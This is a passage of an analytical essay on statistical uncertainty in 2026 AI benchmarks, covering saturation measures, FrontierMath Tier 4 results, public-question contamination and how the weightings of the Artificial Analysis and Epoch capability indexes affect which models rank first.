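Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew most of them from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and added others to cover types that were missing. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, call the result *R*, and calculate

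saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and falls toward 0 as they spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the study labels "high", for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant, although age and test size were the most consistent predictors in an analysis of all the factors together.

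The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats long tests. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The table shows the effect when the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%.

| Questions | Index with the square root | Index with the full number |
|---|---|---|
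| 198 | 0.95 (very high) | 0.49 (moderate) |
| 10,000 | 0.70 (high) | 0.00 (very low) |

On the longer test, the two-point gap is about six ordinary standard errors, so the models clearly differ, yet the study's index would still label the test highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues redid the analysis with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

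The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are, so a test on which all five score 30% can get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

A cruder measure shows how quickly models come to score well on new tests. Deveci and Ataman found that, by late 2025, at least one model had scored 80% or more on 27 of the 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All but two of the other 25 benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025. They also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it.

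### FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 went through this whole cycle in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Those scores are from the version that still contained the errors.

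The corrected version came out on June 12, 2026. In Epoch AI's own tests, which used the same harness and maximum reasoning effort for both models, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI published a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

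Epoch AI scores models on 41 of Tier 4's current 43 problems, leaving out the two that are public. The percentages fit 41 problems well, since 40 correct answers make 97.6% and 36 make 87.8%. GPT-5.5's score is closest to 31 correct answers. The table gives the uncertainty of each lead, assuming that every score comes from a single run. The intervals treat the errors of the two models being compared as unrelated, while the p-values cover every possible overlap between the problems they missed.

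| Comparison | Problems solved | Lead | 95% interval | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 36 and 31 | 12.2 points | −4.8 to 28.7 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Astra and Fable 5.1 | 40 and 36 | 9.8 points | −2.5 to 23.3 | 0.13 or 0.22 |

Neither lead is statistically significant, no matter which problems the models missed. The nine-problem difference between Astra and GPT-5.5 is significant, with a p-value of at most about 0.01, although the two scores come from different testers. The test could therefore show progress over several releases, but not which of two close competitors was ahead.

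Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is smaller in points than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, but it may reflect a larger difference in ability. GPT-5.5 had 3.1 right answers for every wrong one and Fable 5 had 7.2, which is 2.3 times as many. Astra had 40 right answers and one wrong, a ratio 5.6 times Fable 5.1's. On the S-shaped curve, that is about twice as large a difference in ability. But if Astra had missed one more problem, its ratio would have been 2.7 times Fable 5.1's, and the two differences would have been almost equal.

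By September 12, three months after the corrected version came out, Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated. By then, at least one model had solved each problem in at least one attempt. Astra solved the last unsolved problem, although its published score shows that it missed a different one in that run. 量子位 reported that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said Astra's solution was close to his own, while earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

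Tier 4 had lost much of its power to separate models even earlier. In the exact test, a lead of fewer than six problems is never significant, so if a model misses only five, even a perfect score isn't significantly better. A model reaches that point with 36 right answers out of 41, which is what Fable 5 scored. The equivalent score is 25 (83%) on a 30-problem AIME and 193 (97%) on GPQA Diamond. Repeated runs can make the comparison on the same problems more precise, but they don't show how the models would do on harder ones.

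Replacing a saturated test with a much harder one can leave all the models with scores near zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write its solution as a proof that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, solved none.

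Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were 12 points apart on Tier 4 but tied at 0% here. A score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, and Astra's two solutions are too few to make its lead statistically significant. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the problems. It solved two of those three in only one of three attempts each, so a single run can easily miss problems that a model is able to solve.

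### How public questions can close a gap

A benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data if they are public. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the questions and solves the others with probability *p*. Its expected score is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

If the stronger of two models can solve 90% of a test's questions without memorized answers and the weaker can solve 70%, the true gap is 20 points. If both have memorized half the answers, they score 95% and 85%, and the gap falls to 10 points because the weaker model had more questions it couldn't solve. If only the weaker model has memorized half the answers, the gap is 5 points, and if it has memorized two thirds, the models tie at 90%. Developers can get a similar effect by training a model on many problems in the same style, without copying any test questions.

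A 2026 comparison suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. It covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish. For each score level, usually in steps of 5 percentage points, the analysts counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

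Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of tests also differ in other ways. All three tests the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private, so a weakness in that kind of reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of secrecy. Some testers also run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. The analysts also had to judge which of the roughly 110 data points to keep, because many benchmarks lacked results for some important models. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make the first selection, then changed some of its choices.

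Several of the "private" tests were not fully private either. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use before the correction, along with their solutions. This could have raised its models' scores and so exaggerated the lag of open-weight models, but GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI could see. It solved 25% of those and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI.

An experiment with new problems also found a large gap. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and had 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, while the only system that used an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, solved none. That difference is statistically significant even with only ten problems (p = 0.02). The experts judged the open-weight system generally less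 capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025, which would put it more than nine months behind. But the experiment tested only one open-weight system in one field, and the software around the model may have held it back.

Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to detect anything but a large difference. They also measured how close the top five models' scores were to each other, not how far open-weight models trail. Keeping questions secret can prevent memorization, but a private test will still saturate once the best models can solve nearly all of it, as Tier 4 did.

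### When a tie on an easy test is a real tie

Equal scores on a saturated test may show that models really are equally good at tasks of that difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues similarly say that if a test measures a task well, scores bunched near the maximum may mean that the models have mastered the task.

The reply works well for MaScQA. Neither version of the Qwen model missed more than 5.2% of the problems, so their results can have differed on at most about 10%. Even at that rate, if each took the test once, the 90% interval extends only about 2 points either side of the observed difference. The two versions are therefore equivalent within about 2.2 points on exam questions of this kind. There is little reason to prefer the trained version for someone who only needs answers to such questions, but strong reason to prefer it for problems like those in FrontierMat.

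A tie on a short test is weaker evidence that two models are equally good at questions of that difficulty. If two models each solve 29 of 30 AIME problems, their true average scores could still be several points apart. A tie also doesn't show equal ability if one of the models has memorized the answers, because the tie may then disappear on new questions of the same difficulty.

Even when two models' true scores are within a point of each other, they can differ enough to matter on longer tasks. Suppose one model gets 99% of simple steps right and another gets 99.9%, so they are 0.9 points apart on a test of single steps. If a task has 100 such steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, the first model completes the task 37% of the time and the second 90%. Models that can notice and fix their own mistakes will do better than this, but a test of single steps doesn't measure that ability.

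## Combined indexes and how the choice of tests decides who leads

A composite index contains more questions than most single benchmarks, and its makers can replace a test once it saturates. But they also have to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts. When the leading models are only a point or two apart, those choices can determine which model comes first.

### A weighted average of nine tests

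Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, has four categories worth 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis runs five of the index's nine tests more than once and averages the results.

| Test | Task | Weight | Questions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | long office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | work in business software | 5% | 657 | 1 |
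| GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific research at the command line | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | factual recall without false answers | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
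| HLE-Diamond | expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

A 10-point lead on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to a model's index score, and the same lead on GDP.pdf adds 0.5 points. The science category and the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond together make up 30% of the index, so a model can rank first without being the best at reasoning.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share of the maximum score with the formula (rating − 500) / 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October, 1,812, which converts to 65.6%. At the test's official weight of 15%, that added 9.8 points to its total. The 2,000-point range is also a choice, and halving it would make every rating difference count twice as much without changing the official weight.

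The grading also affects the totals. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' totals changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Three versions in early September

GPT-6 Astra's place in the index changed twice within days of its release, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

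| Version | Main changes | GPT-6 Astra's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | new graders | 61 points, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.2 (September 4) | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA Diamond removed | second to Claude Fable 5.1, 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.3 (by September 9) | harder Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench-AA in place of a banking test | tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol |

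The change reversed the order of Astra and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63 points, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gave Astra 61 on the same version. On version 4.3, Astra led 53 to 51.

Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew partly because version 4.2 of the index gave less weight to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's rating on this test was about 45 points lower than Sol's, and Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. In version 4.1.1, GDPval-AA and the banking test made up the agents category, with 34% of the weight. Version 4.2 cut the two tests to 15% and gave another 15% to AA-Briefcase, where Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's.

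Version 4.3 replaced tests that made up only 15% of the index's weight. Astra's 7-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the new Terminal-Bench added 0.7 points to its total relative to Fable's. How much the switch helped Astra also depends on how the two models had compared on the old tests. Scores also fell on GDP.pdf, which stayed in the index, after Artificial Analysis changed how it handled oversized page images. Astra's went from 33.2% to 31%, and Sol's from 28.2% to 27%.

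When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, it said that GPQA Diamond had saturated and that more private tests would make the index harder to game. It raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, then to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The company had held back changes to keep the index stable during recent model launches, but decided that leading models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

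When a company revises an index just after a major release, it can influence who comes first if it already knows how the leading models do on a new test and chooses when to add it. Artificial Analysis says it had been planning the changes for months, and the revisions did not consistently favor one developer. Fable 5.1 led version 4.2, the two developers tied on version 4.3, and another Anthropic model led version 5. But even an unbiased revision makes old and new scores incomparable. Someone who saw Astra's score go from 61 to 53 within a few days might think the model had become worse.

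### How the weights decide a close race

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. The announcement gives both models' scores on four of the nine tests:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 42% | 0.6 points for Opus |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 64% | 0.4 for Opus |
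| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 63% | 0.6 for Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 72% | 1.1 for Astra |

Astra gains a net 0.7 points over Opus from these four tests, which make up half of the index. Opus must therefore gain about 1.7 points over Astra from the other five to lead by one point. These figures are approximate because the totals are rounded and Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort level than its total.

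Astra averages 66.6% in the science category and Opus 59.8%. On the rest of the index, Opus averages about 57.4% and Astra 53.8%. If *w* is the weight of science, the two models tie when

6.8 × *w* = 3.6 × (1 − *w*)

which gives a weight of about 35%. Someone who thought science should count for 40% of the index instead of 25% would put Astra first, using the same test results.

A simple way to check a ranking is to leave out one test at a time and scale up the remaining weights. Opus stays ahead whichever of the four tests is left out. Its lead would be about 2.3 points without CritPt and about 0.5 without FrontierCode, though 0.5 is less than the rounding error in the totals.

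Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 had 59 points and GPT-6 Astra still had 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis had regraded every model on CritPt in the meantime, which may explain Opus 5.5's extra point. The same article ranked the new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, while Epoch AI had the two roughly tied on the ECI.

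The revision had a much larger effect on the gap between open-weight and closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was due to become open-weight, trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. An analyst could have used the first figure to argue that open-weight models had nearly caught up, and the second to argue that they were far behind. The best model whose weights were already available trailed by 26 points.

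The greater weight of private tests cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimi's gaps were widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (37%, against 68% for Opus 5.5) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34%, against 63% for Astra). Version 5 added a test on which Kimi was weak, but it also kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi had the highest score of any model, at 67%.

### Why "within 1%" and "within 3 points" can both be right

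According to a Hacker News commenter, Artificial Analysis gives an interval of less than ±1%. That interval covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. The number of questions in each test sets an upper limit on the error that comes from the choice of questions.

The standard error of a weighted average of independent tests is

SE(index) = √(Σ *w*ᵢ² × SEᵢ²)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of test *i* and SEᵢ is its standard error. Scores on a single question range from 0 to 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. The standard error from the choice of questions is then at most 50/√*n* points for a test with *n* questions, however many runs it has.

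The table applies this limit to version 5.0.1. It leaves out AA-Briefcase, because an Elo rating has no such limit, and treats the two parts of AA-Omniscience as one score.

| Test | Largest standard error | Multiplied by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 6.0 points | 0.90 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
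| GDP.pdf | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| **Combined** | | **1.5** |

The combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is 1.5 points, giving a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Adding AA-Briefcase would probably change little. If its rating had a standard error of 50 Elo points, the combined standard error would rise only to 1.6 points. Related questions could increase the error more, because the calculation treats every question as independent.

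The index has more than 5,000 questions, but 95% of the combined variance comes from the four tests at the top of the table, which have only 308 questions between them. Because each test has a fixed weight, the thousands of questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond don't reduce the variance that comes from having only 40 physics problems in CritPt.

The two error figures are compatible. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, as Miller assumes, the randomness in a model's answers would give the version 5.0.1 total a standard error of about 0.7 points, or a 95% interval of ±1.4. An interval of ±1 requires about half that variance, which is plausible because real models solve many questions either every time or never. But with such consistent answers, more of the variation in a model's scores across questions reflects real differences in difficulty, and the error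 from the choice of questions moves closer to its upper limit. A repeatable total can still be a poor guide to how a model would do on new questions.

If two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.5 points. At that limit, a lead has to reach 3 points to be significant. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is too small to show which model would lead on another set of questions of the same kinds.

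### How the ECI weighs its tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed weights. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and few models have taken all of them. A plain average would lower a model's score for having taken the harder tests. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, the two numbers that define the S-shaped curve relating capability to score on that benchmark (*Methodology*). Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models score 70% on one test and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and Epoch AI's method accounts for that when estimating the capability of a model that has taken only the second.

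The slope determines how many ECI points a difference in scores corresponds to. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the ECI should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so a 10-point lead on WeirdML counts for about as much as a 24-point lead on ARC-AGI.

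The fitting process also decides how strongly each benchmark pulls on a model's estimate. Let *μ* be the expected score. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 2*σ*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), where *σ* measures how noisy the benchmark is. The curve's steepness at that point is *αμ*(1 − *μ*). Dividing the square of the steepness by the variance gives the approximate pull:

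pull = *α*² × *μ*(1 − *μ*) / (4*σ*²)

If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence. A benchmark has only 8% as much influence when a model's expected score is 98% as when it is 50%. Saturated tests therefore lose most of their influence without being removed, whereas GPQA Diamond had to be removed from the Intelligence Index.

People still choose which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it looks for diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used tests. It leaves out tests scored with Elo ratings because the curves need scores between 0 and 1. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards.

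The method also estimates only one capability for each model. If a model is unusually good at mathematics, the fit treats its high mathematics scores as noise that is independent across benchmarks. Five mathematics tests then count as five separate pieces of evidence for high capability, though they may all reflect the same strength. Adding more of them would raise the model's score and narrow its interval, even if the model had not improved at anything else. Astra's separate scores are 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, so the balance between subjects can affect its combined score.

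### What the ECI's intervals cover

The current Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and a model's ECI is its average capability across them. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI converts every set of values separately:

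ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*(Claude 3.5 Sonnet)) / (*C*(GPT-5) − *C*(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150, so neither has an interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

Suppose the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 5% too small. A model that should score 170, which is 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would score 42 points above it instead, or 172. A model that should score 167 would rise by almost as much, so the gap between the two would grow only from 3 points to about 3.2. Such errors widen both models' intervals but hardly affect which model is ahead.

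An older set of ECI data seems to contain a great deal of shared uncertainty. Epoch AI published it with its analysis of how long models stay in first place:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Length below | Length above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 139.3 to 147.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
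| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 163.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

GPT-5 has an interval here, but the current method would not give it one, so these figures probably come from the earlier method. The part of each interval above the score also grows steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. Uncertainty about how far to stretch the whole scale would produce this pattern, while separate errors for each model would be unlikely to produce something so regular.

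The overlap between the intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is therefore nearly useless for judging which model is better. If their errors were independent, intervals of this width would give the difference a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and a model with a three-point lead would have only a 73% chance of being more capable. Using its newer method, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which it led by about three points. The two calculations concern different models and data, but much of the difference between 73% and 99% must come from whether shared errors cancel. The best way to compare two models is to subtract one model's capability from the other's in every plausible set of estimates and count how often the result is positive.

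For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the gap itself was also too small to settle the order, which changed twice in 2026:

| Data | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June announcement | 161 | about 159 | Fable 5 by 2 |
| Older set (above) | 161.0 | 161.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 |
| Data to August | 162.5 | 161.7 | Fable 5 by 0.8 |

The June figures come from a news report, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, and are less reliable than those in the other two rows. A new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the scores of every other model that took it. New results for the two models may also have changed their scores.

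### Different strengths behind equal totals

HLE-Diamond is a small example of how a total score can mislead. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 4 points overall, but both scored 78% on the 500 reasoning questions. Opus's whole lead came from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and Astra scored 50%.

The tie at 78% is better evidence of equality than most ties. Each model missed about 110 of the 500 questions, so there can be at most about 220 that only one of them got right. Even with 220, the 90% interval for the difference would extend only about 5 points to either side, and with 100 it would extend about 3.3 points. Astra led by 11 points on CritPt, which also tests reasoning, but that lead is between four and five problems out of 40 and could easily disappear with a new set.

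Opus 5.5 led three of version 5's nine tests, the most of any model. Astra led two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder Full led one each. Some of this variety is luck, but Kimi's results are too uneven for luck to explain. It scored 67% on one command-line test and 34% on another command-line test about science, where Astra scored 63%.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Burnham looked for such patterns across many benchmarks using principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first was general capability, since models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest.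 Claude models were relatively strong at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and at understanding images. A single index therefore summarizes models of widely different ability reasonably well, but among models with nearly equal totals, most of the remaining difference is of this second kind.

Even equal scores in every subject wouldn't show that two models make the same mistakes. A simple measure compares how often the models agree about being right or wrong with how often they would agree by chance:

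*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models A and B from the worked case scored 90.9% and 87.9% on 198 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 79.9% of questions and both wrong on 1.1%, so they would agree on 81.0%. They agreed on 184 questions, or 92.9%, which gives a *κ* of 0.63. A *κ* of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models were right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Correcting for chance agreement matters because two models that each score 95% must agree on at least 90% of the questions.

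Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), extended this measure to account for which wrong answers models prefer and how much probability they give them. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a similar result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

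These studies support one kind of convergence, since the better models of the time had similar mistakes as well as similar scores. But both studies predate the frontier models of 2026, and some of the agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong for the same answer. And if one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models will choose it.
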